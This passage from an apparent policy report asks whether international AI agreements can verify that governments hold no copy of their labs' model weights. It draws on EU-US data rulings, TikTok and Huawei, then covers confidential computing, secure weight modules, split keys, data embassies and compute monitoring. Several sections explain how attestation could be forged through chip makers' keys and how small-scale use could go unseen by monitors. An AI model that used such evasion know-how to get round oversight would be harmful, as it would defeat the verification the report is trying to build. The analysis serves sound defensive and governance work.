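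Klingvall is right about the FTC's job. But Schrems's campaign group, noyb, argues that government access is open to the same problem. The Data Protection Review Court is part of the executive branch despite its name, and the president can change the order that makes it independent at any time (noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*). This seems the stronger point for anyone worried about American agencies. Even the protection Congress gave FTC members by statute failed, and the court's judges have no such statute. Duball reports that Schrems is preparing a third challenge.

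Section 702's expiry has so far made little practical difference to Europeans, because collection can continue until March 2027. The administration should have declassified the surveillance court's ruling in September, but the ruling was still secret on 28 November, and EPIC, an American privacy group, had sued to get it (Rijo (2026), *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*). The Commission is therefore vouching for the law without being able to read one of the latest rulings on it.

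The framework would not necessarily be safer in court if Congress let collection under Section 702 end in March. That would remove one of the two powers the Court of Justice objected to in 2020, but the presidential order on spying abroad would remain, and American agencies don't need a company's cooperation to use it. If the president tried to replace Section 702 with an executive order, the Commission would have to assess a power it has never examined.

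### The same test for China

The European Commission has never declared China's data protection adequate, so a company that sends Europeans' data there must itself show that the data will have protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. In May 2025 the Irish data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mainly for failing to show this for European users' data that its staff in China could open remotely. The regulator found that TikTok hadn't properly assessed the risk from Chinese laws, including the National Intelligence Law and the Counter-Espionage Law, which the company itself had identified as departing from EU standards.

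The inquiry also showed the risk of relying on what companies report. TikTok had told the regulator throughout the inquiry that it didn't store European users' data on servers in China. In April 2025 it disclosed that it had found some there in February. TikTok says it has deleted that data, that the Chinese authorities have never asked it for European users' data, and that it has never given them any. It appealed against the decision.

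The regulator and the Court of Justice both asked what the law would allow the foreign government to do. The regulator didn't need evidence that Chinese officials had taken anything, and the court hadn't needed to establish that American agencies had read Schrems's messages. The United States eventually passed that test, at least for now, after changing its rules. China has made no comparable change for Europeans, and the Commission has not tried to negotiate one.

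### TikTok's offer to the United States

American officials worried that the Chinese government might use its power over TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, to get data on the app's roughly 170 million American users, or might secretly influence which videos they saw.

TikTok tried to settle both issues with a contract. In August 2022, after long negotiations, it submitted a draft agreement of about 90 pages to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments that reviews foreign investments for security risks. A separate American subsidiary, with directors approved by the government, would control American users' data. Oracle would store the data in its cloud and inspect the source code. It would also build the app from the inspected code, to prevent the mismatch between code and binaries that the analysts in Banbury had been unable to resolve.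 Other outside firms would audit the arrangement, and the government could have the app shut down in the United States if TikTok broke certain terms.

TikTok began to carry out much of the draft agreement without waiting for it to be signed, and says it spent more than $2 billion. On paper, the draft went further than anything Britain had agreed with Huawei. Huawei owned the centre that evaluated its equipment, whereas Oracle was an independent American company that already worked for the American government.

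### Why the government refused

The US government stopped substantive negotiations after August 2022 and told TikTok in March 2023 that ByteDance would have to sell. In April 2024, Congress passed a law that barred app stores from distributing TikTok and hosting companies from supporting it after 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance had given up control.

TikTok sued, and the government had to explain in court why the draft agreement wasn't good enough. It argued that TikTok's source code had about two billion lines and that Oracle would need about three years to review it. That is about 1.8 million lines a day, and ByteDance's engineers would keep changing the code during the review. The government said that it lacked the resources to monitor compliance itself and might never detect a violation. Under the draft, ByteDance would still have received some American data for ordinary business, and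 engineers in China would still have written much of the code.

The government also said it didn't trust ByteDance to comply, and it had some reason not to. In December 2022 ByteDance admitted that employees, including some in China, had looked up journalists' TikTok data to try to find out who was leaking company information. The company dismissed four people. Press reports and an internal investigation had exposed the lookups, and no public evidence connected them to the Chinese government.

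TikTok replied that the government had never properly explained what was wrong with the draft agreement, that nobody had shown that China had obtained American users' data, and that a power to shut down the app was a strong deterrent. That power is a real deterrent, but ByteDance would have had little to fear from it if the government could not tell when the company had broken the agreement.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the law on 6 December 2024, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it on 17 January 2025. Neither court found that China had taken Americans' data through TikTok, and both said they had not relied on the government's classified evidence. The Supreme Court gave weight to officials' national security judgment and accepted that the government could act on a reasonable prediction that China might use its power over ByteDance to get the data. The justices based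 their decision on what Chinese law and ByteDance's position made possible, which is similar to how the EU's judges had reasoned about the United States.

TikTok's lawyers could offer more servers, auditors and American directors, but the objection was to the parent company's government, and nothing TikTok offered could change China's laws. A cooperative AI lab might face a similar problem.

### A new owner

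President Trump put off enforcing the law five times while he looked for a buyer. On 22 January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's American data and the security of its recommendation algorithm. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an investor backed by the Abu Dhabi state, each own 15 percent. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the law's 20 percent limit. Other investors, several of them existing ByteDance shareholders, own most of the rest.

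The technical arrangements closely resemble the rejected draft. Oracle stores American users' data and checks the source code. The venture retrains ByteDance's recommendation algorithm on American data, reportedly under a licence, and ByteDance still runs the app's American advertising and online shopping. Some members of Congress questioned whether this satisfied the law, which forbids the new business to cooperate with ByteDance on the algorithm. Oracle still has to read a huge and changing body of code, and this has not become much easier. The main difference is that the people in charge of American users' data no longer report to a Chinese parent company.

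The sale makes a real difference, because a request from the Chinese government to ByteDance would now need the cooperation of managers who have no duty to obey it. But the sale could not retrieve any data that somebody in China had already copied.

ByteDance also needed Beijing's approval to hand over the algorithm, because in August 2020 China had added recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that companies need permission to export. A state that wanted a neutral party to hold a Chinese lab's weights would probably need the same permission. The US Commerce Department could raise a similar obstacle for an American lab, as its June 2026 order to Anthropic suggests.

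### Why the outcomes differed

Better inspection did not lead to greater trust. Britain removed Huawei from its 5G networks even though vetted British analysts had had access to the company's source code for years. The United States turned down an offer that would have given an American company control over how TikTok's app was built. The EU accepted American assurances three times without ever examining an American intelligence agency's systems.

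Alliances explain part of this difference. Britain and the United States treat China as a hostile power in cyberspace, while most EU governments share intelligence with Washington and their companies depend on American cloud services. If negotiators judged only by proven behaviour, they might well trust Washington less than Beijing. The Snowden documents showed American agencies collecting foreigners' data from companies on a huge scale, whereas no public evidence shows that China exploited Huawei's equipment in British networks or took American users' data from TikTok. But China may have kept its secrets better, so this comparison isn't a reason to trust Beijing more.

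The EU also set an easier standard. It accepts that American agencies collect Europeans' data, provided that they follow certain rules, and a state can publish such rules. London and Washington were trying to rule out hidden Chinese access altogether, which no rule or inspection could do. For model weights, the European method could help to check an agreement that let a government hold a copy under conditions, but it could not show that a government had no copy.

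Legal pressure from Europe changed the US government's behaviour. Because American companies needed European data, the US government offered an ombudsperson after losing in court in 2015, and new limits on surveillance and a review court after losing again in 2020. Huawei and TikTok also made large concessions, but a company cannot limit its own government's powers, and the Chinese government didn't offer to limit them.

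Britain, the EU and the United States could also protect themselves without establishing whether a foreign government had access. Britain could tell its phone companies what equipment to buy, the EU can forbid companies to export data, and Congress could shut TikTok out of American app stores. Putting TikTok's American business under new owners worked, to the extent it did, because the data and the managers were then subject to American law. A foreign state has no equivalent power over weights that a lab trains and stores in its own country. New shareholders would not help much, since the lab's staff and computers would still be under the host government's jurisdiction. The foreign state could ban the lab's products from its own market, but if the host government had a copy of the model, it could keep using it.

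## Can hardware or shared custody put weights beyond the host government's reach?

A lab that cannot copy its own weights cannot give its government a copy, whatever the law says. Four arrangements, most of them designed for other purposes, might bring a lab closer to that position: protected chips that keep weights hidden during use, a sealed device built to hold one model, a decryption key split between countries, and a data centre that the local police may not enter. All four could make it harder for a host government to get the weights quietly, but none would yet stop a determined one, mainly because the people or companies that make the chips and hold the keys are also subject to a government.

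### Protected chips

Encrypted weights normally become readable to whoever runs the machine once its chips decrypt them for use. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory with keys that the operating system and the administrators never have. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the current version for AI, in which Intel's technology protects the central processor and Nvidia's protects the graphics chips that do most of the computation. The links between the chips carry only encrypted data.

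Before a lab sends weights to such a machine, it asks for an attestation, a signed statement of what software the machine loaded when it started. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains how this works on Nvidia's Hopper chips. When the chip starts, it creates a signing key and signs it with a permanent identity key built into the hardware. Nvidia certifies the identity key. The lab checks this chain of signatures, compares the software's fingerprint with that of a program it has already examined, and releases the decryption key only if both checks pass.

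Attestation could solve a problem that British analysts in Banbury couldn't: they could read Huawei's source code but couldn't confirm that Huawei's equipment ran it. A foreign verifier could examine a program to check that it has no command for exporting weights, then confirm from abroad that a lab's machines were running it. If an official ordered an administrator to copy the files, the copies would be encrypted.

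Confidential computing slows models only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7 percent for a Llama model with eight billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. According to Gekker and colleagues, Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to the machines that serve customers. They add that the technology lets a lab keep control of its weights while running a model on hardware it doesn't own. OpenAI could have delivered o3 to Los Alamos this way, though nothing public shows whether it did.

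An attestation covers only the machine that issues it. A lab could run its model on a thousand protected machines, all with valid attestations, and keep an unencrypted copy elsewhere. The lab also normally holds the decryption key, so a government could order it to load the weights onto an unprotected machine. To prevent that, someone other than the lab would have to control the key.

The verifier must also trust the hardware. *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes a way to attest to a model's properties, assumes that an attacker controls the computer but that the Intel and Nvidia chips work as described. It lists theft of the signing key as one way to forge an attestation, and warns that keys can leak through side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long a computation takes. In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines defeated the protections on some chips. A cloud customer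 may reasonably accept that risk because few thieves can get into a guarded data centre, but a host government can get into any data centre on its territory.

### The secure weight module

Even the best protected chips depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker and colleagues instead propose a secure weight module, a sealed device that stores a model and does all its computing inside. The user sends a prompt and gets back an answer. The device has no operating system and accepts only the few instructions needed to run a model.

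The designers would divide the device's memory into two parts. One would store the weights and could be written only once, and the other would hold prompts, answers and intermediate results. Fixed pathways would connect the two parts and keep the weights from crossing into the second. A separate monitor would raise a fault if the chip did anything unexpected, and the device would erase its secrets if somebody tried to open it.

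Banks and governments already keep cryptographic keys in sealed devices called hardware security modules. These contain fairly simple electronics, whereas a similar device for model weights needs the equivalent of a full AI chip. Researchers also spent decades working out which operations on a key are safe to allow, but they have no comparable theory for AI models. A model's answers always reveal something about its weights, and someone with enough answers could train an imitation without opening the device. Proposed remedies include adding noise, returning less detailed output and watching for suspicious patterns of questions, but the problem remains unsolved.

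Nobody has built a complete module. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and Gekker and colleagues think the full module is probably several years from production. The experts they consulted ranked the module eighth in importance among AI security projects and confidential computing fourth.

The chapter proposes in a single sentence that the modules could support "international multilateral verification regimes" by providing a basis for verifiable commitments about who can use a model and where. This is the claim that matters most to a foreign verifier, but the chapter doesn't describe such a regime. It does identify the hardest question, which is who would create, hold and replace the keys. The manufacturer does this by default for today's protected chips, but Gekker and colleagues think the modules may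 need a different arrangement.

If the device worked as planned, a government that seized one would get much less than a copy of the weights. Officials could query the model, perhaps without the lab seeing what they asked, but they couldn't remove its safeguards, train it further on classified data or copy it. Verification would also be easier, because an inspector could check a list of numbered devices instead of looking for one suspicious access to the weights among tens of thousands.

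### Two keys out of three

If one person holds the key, a government can obtain it with a single court order. A lab can avoid this by splitting the key among several people so that none of them can use it alone. The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key in the equation of a straight line.

In a toy example, the key is the number 7, and numbers wrap round at 11, so 11 counts as 0 and 12 counts as 1. The lab picks a secret random number, say 5, and works out 7 + 5*x* for *x* = 1, 2 and 3. The results are 12, 17 and 22, which wrap round to 1, 6 and 0. The lab gives the 1 to a holder in the United States, the 6 to a holder in China and the 0 to a holder in Switzerland. It then destroys the key and the random number.

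Any two holders can recover the key. Holders of the American and Chinese shares can work out that the line rises by 5 at each step. The key is one step back from the American share of 1, which gives −4 and wraps round to 7. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because a single share fits all 11 possible keys. For example, a share of 1 fits a key of 0 if the random number was 1, and a key of 2 if it was 10. Real keys have about 10^77 possible values, but the method is the same.

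If an American lab split its key this way, the US government could order the American holder to surrender a share but would still need one from China or Switzerland. If each foreign holder had an independent 10 percent chance of giving in to American pressure, the government would have a 19 percent chance of getting enough shares. Requiring all three shares would cut that to 1 percent, but any holder could then lock the lab out of its own model by refusing to cooperate or losing its share. If each share had an independent 5 percent chance of being unavailable when needed, the lab would be locked out 14 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent under the two-of-three rule. The two-of-three rule would also let the Chinese and Swiss holders unlock the model without the Americans if they had the encrypted file.

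A split key protects the weights only while they are in storage. When the lab wants to serve customers, two holders send their shares, a machine rebuilds the key, and the chips decrypt the weights. From then on, the weights are in the memory of every group of chips that runs the model. An official who can read that memory doesn't need the key. Splitting the key is therefore a good way to protect a stored backup, but it doesn't protect a leading lab's best model, which runs day and night.

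The holders could agree to send their shares only to protected chips with a valid attestation. The lab could then not move the model to an unprotected machine without the holders' agreement. This combination is better than either method alone, but the holders would rely on the chip maker's signature. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind mentions cryptography that computes directly on encrypted data as an alternative. That would remove the need to trust the chip with readable weights, but these methods have so far been much slower than ordinary computing.

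### Data centres with immunity

In 2007, cyberattacks knocked out Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites. Estonia later decided to keep copies of its most important government data abroad, and in June 2017 it signed a treaty with Luxembourg to create what it calls a data embassy. e-Estonia, the country's digital showcase, describes it as a data centre under Estonian control that can run critical services as well as store backups.

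The *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (Chambre des Députés, 2017) protects the premises from search and requisition. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's approval, though the treaty presumes approval in a fire or another dangerous emergency. Estonia's equipment is immune from every form of legal process. Either country can end the treaty with 24 months' notice, after which Luxembourg may return the data only to Estonia. The government's explanation to Luxembourg's parliament adds that the centre is not legally an embassy and that the treaty gives no immunity to people. The treaty would therefore not stop the police from questioning a technician who worked there.

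This treaty protects Estonian data from Luxembourg but not from Estonia, whereas model weights would need protection from the lab's own government. If the United States opened a similar centre abroad for American labs, the US government would be the only party with a guaranteed right to enter. Keeping the weights from that government would require giving the immunity to another party, such as an international organisation. That is plausible, since Luxembourg already hosts data centres for international organisations.

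Even then, the lab's staff would be a weak point. Suppose an international body ran the centre in Luxembourg and stored an American lab's weights there. US officials couldn't search the centre, but they could order the lab's managers in San Francisco to retrieve the weights, because the CLOUD Act covers data that an American company controls abroad. The arrangement would work only if the managers couldn't withdraw the weights. If the centre were in California instead, it would also depend on the US government respecting its immunity, which US police could easily violate.

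Saudi Arabia proposed a more commercial version in April 2025. Its draft Global AI Hub Law would create three kinds of data centre, according to CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025). A foreign government could run a private hub under its own law, with immunities similar to a diplomatic mission's, some of which would cover staff. A company could run an extended hub, also under a foreign country's law. In a virtual hub, a Saudi provider would store customers' data under the law of the customers' home state, whose courts could issue binding orders about the data that Saudi authorities would help enforce.

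An American lab that put its weights in a virtual hub would therefore make it easier for American courts to reach them. The draft Saudi law would also let the Saudi cabinet end an arrangement to protect national security, or if diplomatic relations broke down. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (May 2026) still described the law as a draft. The Forum recommends that data embassies log every request for access from the state where the data centre stands, and that an independent body such as a joint commission review how the centre operates. For weights, the log would also have to cover requests from the lab's own government.

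Nighat (2026), in *Data embassies*, calls the idea a bet that "legal jurisdiction can substitute for physical control", and notes that drone strikes hit Amazon data centres in West Asia in March 2026. The bet seems reasonable for Estonia, which mainly fears losing its records and has a friendly host. It is much riskier for weights, because a host that broke its promise for half an hour could copy them and keep the copy permanently.

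### The chip maker's government

Nighat also points out that Estonia's data embassy relied on Microsoft and Dell, so a project meant to secure the country's independence runs partly on American technology. The same dependence undermines every arrangement that uses protected chips. If China wanted to verify that an American lab's weights were locked inside chips from Nvidia, Intel or AMD, its evidence would be a certificate from another American company. An American verifier would have the same problem with a Chinese lab that used Huawei's chips.

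Someone who controlled Nvidia's certificate keys could vouch for an identity key that didn't belong to any real chip. An ordinary computer could then pass itself off as a protected one. The foreign keyholders would check the signatures, find them valid and send their shares, and the computer's owner could then read the weights. A government could instead order Nvidia to sign altered software for a real chip.

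The US government tried something similar with Apple. The FBI wanted to search the locked iPhone of one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. An iPhone runs only system software signed by Apple. The US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016), issued on 16 February, required Apple to help. The judge suggested that Apple supply a signed software file that would stop the phone from erasing itself after wrong guesses, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically, and remove the added delays between guesses. Apple had five business days to object.

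Apple objected publicly. In reply, the Justice Department said in a footnote that it could have demanded Apple's source code and private electronic signature instead, but had thought this would be "less palatable to Apple" (quoted in Fortune, 2016). With those, the FBI could have written and signed the software itself. The case ended without a ruling on appeal because the FBI got into the phone with outside help and withdrew its request in March. A federal judge in New York had refused a similar request about another iPhone, so the law remained unsettled.

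The San Bernardino order required Apple to tie the altered software to the phone's unique identifier so that it wouldn't run on any other phone, which protected Apple's other customers. A secret order to a chip maker could include the same restriction, so that altered software would run only on the machines that held a particular lab's weights. Foreign inspectors could then buy a hundred of the same chips, test them thoroughly and find nothing.

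Schneier, in *Another FBI Filing on the San Bernardino iPhone Case*, read the footnote as a threat and compared it to the case of Lavabit, a small encrypted email service. Agee (2014), the appeals judge, recounts the case in *In re*. In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order to record who was communicating with one Lavabit customer, but not what the messages said. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, resisted, and the court eventually ordered him to hand over the private keys that protected all traffic to the service. He responded with an 11-page printout of the keys in tiny, largely illegible type. The court fined him and the company $5,000 a day, and two days later he gave the FBI usable keys and shut the service down.

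Lavabit used only five key pairs for more than 400,000 users, so an order about one customer gave the government the means to read everyone's traffic. The trial judge was satisfied that officials would collect only what the order allowed, but a rival state would not be. Lavabit lost its appeal in April 2014, but the court never decided whether the surveillance statute could require a company to surrender its keys, because Lavabit had not properly raised the issue earlier, as Stanford Law School notes.

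In both cases, the US government sought the kind of help that would defeat attestation, and it did so to get data from one phone and one email account. It would have a much stronger motive to seek that help for a leading AI model. Neither case proves that an American court would make Nvidia sign a false certificate. Nvidia could argue that this would destroy trust in its products worldwide, and it can afford better lawyers than Levison could. The government might also try the Defense Production Act, but the reach of that law is just as uncertain. Chinese law is less ambiguous. The Counter-Terrorism Law of 2015 requires telecom and internet companies to help the authorities with decryption, and a Chinese chip maker would find it hard to refuse a broader request.

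The two sides can't solve this by using a manufacturer they both trust, because no such company makes the most advanced chips. The World Economic Forum notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and neither the United States nor China regards Taiwan as neutral. The verifier could instead put its own protection around the other side's chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions sealed server enclosures and cameras that show signs of tampering. This would make the verifier less dependent on the chip maker, but the lab would have to accept a rival state's equipment next to its most valuable models, and would reasonably suspect that state of using it to spy.

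### Training a model that nobody can copy

Labs can already serve a finished model from protected chips, but training one on them is much harder. Google DeepMind thinks the protection could in principle cover a model's whole life, from the first training run to answering customers, but describes serving as the easier case. During training, researchers constantly change their code, inspect the model when something goes wrong, and save the weights at intervals in case a machine crashes. Any of that code could write the weights to an ordinary drive. To rule this out, somebody outside the lab would have to approve each new program before the chips would run it. A lab racing its competitors would hate the delay, and a foreign approver would learn a great deal about the lab's methods.

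A lab could train on ordinary machines and lock up only the finished model, but the government could have copied the weights during the months of training. This is a serious limitation of the secure weight module, which would protect a model only after the lab had trained it elsewhere and loaded it.

Updates are also a problem, because if the module's store can be written only once, each new version of a model may need a new device. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a more extreme design in which a manufacturer builds the weights permanently into the silicon, so that the model cannot be separated from the chip. Such a model would be very hard to steal over a network, but the lab could not correct it after discovering a dangerous flaw, and the manufacturer would need the weights to make the chip. Labs that release new models every few months are unlikely to adopt this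 design for their best ones, though it might suit an older model that no longer changes.

A lab would also have to keep spare modules as backups, probably at several sites, and the verifier would have to track them all. A workable system would therefore limit copying to approved devices instead of forbidding it.

### Stopping a seizure or revealing it

Tamper-evident devices, which reveal a break-in, are far easier to build against a state than tamper-proof devices, which prevent one, because a state can spend years in a laboratory on a stolen chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts tamper evidence as the minimum for secure boot, which restricts a chip to approved system software. Under this standard, a government might be able to disable secure boot openly, but nobody should be able to do so secretly.

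Split keys help because a host government that needs a foreign keyholder's share has to ask for it. An American nondisclosure order doesn't bind a keyholder in Geneva, and neither does China's duty to keep intelligence work secret. The keyholder could tell the other parties to the agreement the same day. A secret order to the lab would otherwise stay hidden for years, as Yahoo's did. The government could avoid asking only by compromising the chips or finding a copy the keyholders didn't know about.

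Seals and self-erasing devices would also produce false alarms. If a lab had 10,000 modules and 1 percent failed each year, about two would fail every week, and from abroad a failed module might look like one that somebody had opened. Inspectors would have to examine each failed module. A government that wanted to study a module could report it as faulty and delay the inspection, so the agreement would need a short deadline for handing over broken devices.

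An alarm comes too late to recover the weights, but it could still limit the use of a seized module if the device needed regular permission from the foreign keyholders to keep working. Those keyholders could then shut down the lab's products at any time. The Pentagon called Anthropic a supply chain risk partly because it feared that an American company might disable a model during a military operation, so it would be very unlikely to give China a share of that power.

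## What can an agreement rely on if access cannot be ruled out?

Neither inspectors nor hardware can yet show that a host government has no copy of its labs' weights, so an agreement that depended on such proof would be unsafe to sign. Negotiators could instead restrict what governments do with the models. Rules on large-scale use are the most promising, because such use takes thousands of chips, which other states might learn to monitor. A secret copy running on a few servers would probably go undetected.

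### Binding the state instead of the lab

An agreement could assume that both governments have access to their labs' weights, and could bind the states themselves. For example, the states could promise not to use any AI model to attack each other's power grids. The promise would apply whether a lab, an army or a contractor held the weights, and whether the government had obtained them by order or by contract.

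The assumption that access cannot be ruled out is becoming more realistic. The 2026 Cairo Review essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that American labs will stay in private hands but come to resemble defence contractors. It also predicts that Beijing will steer its labs through party channels, planning and the allocation of computing power, which makes a formal takeover less necessary.

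International law already holds a state responsible for what its agencies do, and for companies acting on its instructions. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can't excuse a breach by citing its own law. Beijing could not plead the National Intelligence Law, and Washington could not plead the Defense Production Act. (The United States never ratified the convention but accepts most of it as customary law.)

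A government might still blame a violation on a lab that it claimed not to control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring governments to report violations. A host government would normally learn of a violation on its territory before a foreign verifier did, so its silence could count as a sign of complicity.

Under this kind of agreement, a government could keep a copy of the weights and would be in breach only if it used the copy in a forbidden way. The other parties would have to detect that use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that outsiders may struggle to detect two of the main uses of advanced AI, cyber operations and the development of better AI. Even if the victim of a cyberattack identified the attacker, it might not be able to tell whether the hackers had used a secret copy, a commercial model or no AI at all. A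 ban on such attacks would therefore be easier to apply than a ban on using AI for them.

### Declaring some access and banning the rest

Governments have good reasons to use their labs' models, including testing them for dangers. An agreement could let each government declare its access and treat any undeclared access as a breach. A government might declare which model it uses, for what purpose, and whether it holds the weights or only uses the model through a service. If it holds the weights, it might also declare where they are and the date by which it will delete them.

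The United States would have to declare several kinds of government access to AI models. According to The Cairo Review, a June 2026 executive order created a voluntary 30-day process for giving the government access to models before release, including for classified tests. The United States would also have to declare the presence of o3 at Los Alamos and Claude on the Pentagon's networks.

Declarations help because a claim about something that exists is easier to check than a claim that something doesn't exist, as *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) points out. Inspectors could visit a declared machine and compare a fingerprint of its weights with the declared one. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights file. It changes if anybody alters a single weight, but it doesn't reveal the weights.

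A list would also make leaks more useful. A leaked contract to deliver a model to an unlisted site would prove a breach. Without a list, the same contract would show only that a lab had done business with its government.

A government that wanted a secret copy of the weights could declare one copy and hide another. The total number of chips is limited, so each chip that verifiers account for leaves fewer for forbidden work. But a file can be copied any number of times, so a hundred accurate entries on a list of declared copies are no evidence that there isn't another. In China, the officials who compiled the list might not know about a copy that an intelligence officer had obtained from an engineer.

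The declared purpose would also be hard to check. The Cairo Review cites reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to help find vulnerabilities in Chinese networks, presumably for future attacks. The agency also defends American government networks, and both jobs involve looking for flaws. If Washington declared its use of the model as "cybersecurity testing", China could not tell which job it meant. An agreement could limit testers to service access so that the lab logged their requests, but the host government might forbid the lab to share the logs.

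Governments might also refuse to declare classified uses for reasons other than cheating. Harack and colleagues mention that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he feared foreign powers could use what they learned about his security forces to attack his regime. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of the weapons he was suspected of hiding. A state that refuses to declare a permitted but classified use of a model could likewise be wrongly suspected of cheating.

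### Checking use through computing power

*Verification for International AI Governance*, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* all propose checking how states use AI by monitoring chips. Advanced chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and fewer than 20 facilities make them. If a verifier knew where a state's chips were and what they had been used for, the state would have little computing power left for work the agreement forbids.

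*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that states may spend billions of dollars to evade the rules. It proposes measures meant to make violations far harder, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. Inspectors would count chips, watch them with cameras and rerun samples of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust.

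One of the paper's more promising proposals is to slow the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links inside it, but a link to the outside that is too slow for joining a large training run and still fast enough for sending text answers. This might stop a state from secretly training a new model, but it would do little to stop a government from running its copy of a finished one.

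*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also assumes that states are determined to hide violations. It proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so that a cheating state would have to defeat all of them. Three use technology: security features inside chips, devices that tap the links between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and spying. States could start using the human layers soon, but a cheating state could probably evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

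Harack and colleagues assume that a state will cheat whenever it can get away with it. In their scheme, hardware in each data centre records fingerprints of everything the chips run. The state later sends the full records to a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. Computers there confirm that the records match the fingerprints, test whether the work broke the rules, and release only the result, so the rival state never sees the model. The scheme might also cover armies, which could keep monitored chips in containers at secret locations.

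Checking every request to a model would take too much computing power, so the verifier could pick requests to check at random after the hardware had recorded their fingerprints. If 1 percent of the requests broke the rules, a sample of 500 would have a 99.3 percent chance of including at least one violation. If only one request in a million broke them, the chance would be 0.05 percent.

Harack and colleagues think that states can't verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. That is encouraging for an agreement on how states use AI, but none of the three papers tries to show that a government has no copy of its labs' weights. They mostly treat a state and its labs as a single party that must prove its compliance, so it doesn't matter which of them holds the weights.

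The papers are cautious where they come close to discussing access. Harack and colleagues suggest confining all copies of a model to a few guarded places, but they write that a state could show a verifier its laws and still find it very hard to prove that it wasn't secretly violating those laws. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* doesn't necessarily cover AI companies' general cybersecurity, though it notes that some of its methods could help with that.

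### Why small-scale use would escape

Verification through computing power works best for activities that need a lot of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. For example, 5,000 chips running for three months use about 11 million chip-hours. A government running a copied model on one eight-chip server would use about 70,000 chip-hours in a year, or 0.6 percent as much.

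A state could hide servers like this within the verifier's margin of error. Suppose the state declares 100,000 chips and the verifier can account for 99 percent of their work. The remaining 1 percent is equivalent to the work of 1,000 chips, enough for 125 eight-chip servers. The state could also run the model on a few chips it never declared. To find them, inspectors would have to check small computer rooms all over the country, and perhaps powerful home computers.

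The paper presents this limit partly as an advantage, because it keeps governments from monitoring everyone's computers. But the paper concedes that a leading model might be dangerous even if few people use it. Harack and colleagues are more worried, and write that relatively little use might be enough to create a biological or cyber weapon. Small changes to a model also take little computing power, so a government could remove its safeguards without attracting attention.

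Two of the six layers, security features in the chips and taps on the links between chips, might detect small-scale use. They could show that a model's weights stay encrypted, that only approved chips can decrypt them, and that the verifier knows about every use. However, both sides would have to trust the hardware and install it before anyone made an unencrypted copy.

Even so, monitoring chips would greatly limit what a government could do with a hidden copy. The government could still use it to attack a few targets or study the model, but would struggle to secretly train a much stronger successor or run the model for a whole army.

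### Promises about law

Governments could also promise each other that their laws limit access to weights. The closest precedent is the OECD's *Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data Held by Private Sector Entities* (2022). The OECD's 38 members, mostly rich democracies, adopted it along with the European Union. It sets out seven principles. Access must have a basis in law, a legitimate aim and suitable approval, and officials must handle the data securely. The government must also be open about its rules, accept effective oversight and offer a remedy to people whose rights it violates.

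In a version for weights, each government could publish the laws that let it demand a model, the purposes they allow and the officials who must approve a demand. It could also promise to warn the other parties before changing those laws. For instance, the United States would have to notify China before Congress revived the broad power over business records that lapsed in 2020. Because the laws are public, this promise would be one of the easier ones to check.

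The OECD declaration offers very little protection for model weights. It covers only information about identifiable people, and it is not legally binding, as Eurojust's *OECD Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data* (2023) notes. The members drew the principles from their existing laws and practices, and each interprets them in line with its own law. Domestic bodies such as courts and parliamentary committees provide the oversight, with no foreign inspectors. Companies may publish total numbers of government requests only as national law allows, so the American practice of reporting them in ranges that start at zero is acceptable.

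The declaration also sets no safeguards for data that companies sell to governments or disclose voluntarily, though its signatories noted calls for more work on the subject. A declaration on model weights with the same gap would not cover the contracts through which the US government is known to have obtained models.

According to the 2022 OECD text, oversight bodies "are protected from interference". The Trump administration nevertheless removed most of the American surveillance watchdog's members in January 2025, which is a further reason for caution.

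China is not an OECD member and did not adopt the declaration. It would be very unlikely to sign the current wording, which contrasts the signatories with countries whose access to data is "unconstrained, unreasonable, arbitrary or disproportionate". Even if the wording were neutral, Washington would have to trust legal limits that, in Donald Clarke's view, no Chinese court can enforce against the state. Either government could also obey every principle in the declaration and still get a copy of the weights, provided it followed its own procedure.

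### Accepting the same uncertainty

Two states could also sign an agreement knowing that neither can check the other, which is reciprocal in the weak sense that both accept the same uncertainty. In the usual theory of cooperation between rivals, which Harack and colleagues illustrate with the prisoner's dilemma, each side keeps its promises because the other would notice cheating and retaliate. If neither side would notice, each has to decide whether the agreement is worth the risk that the other is cheating.

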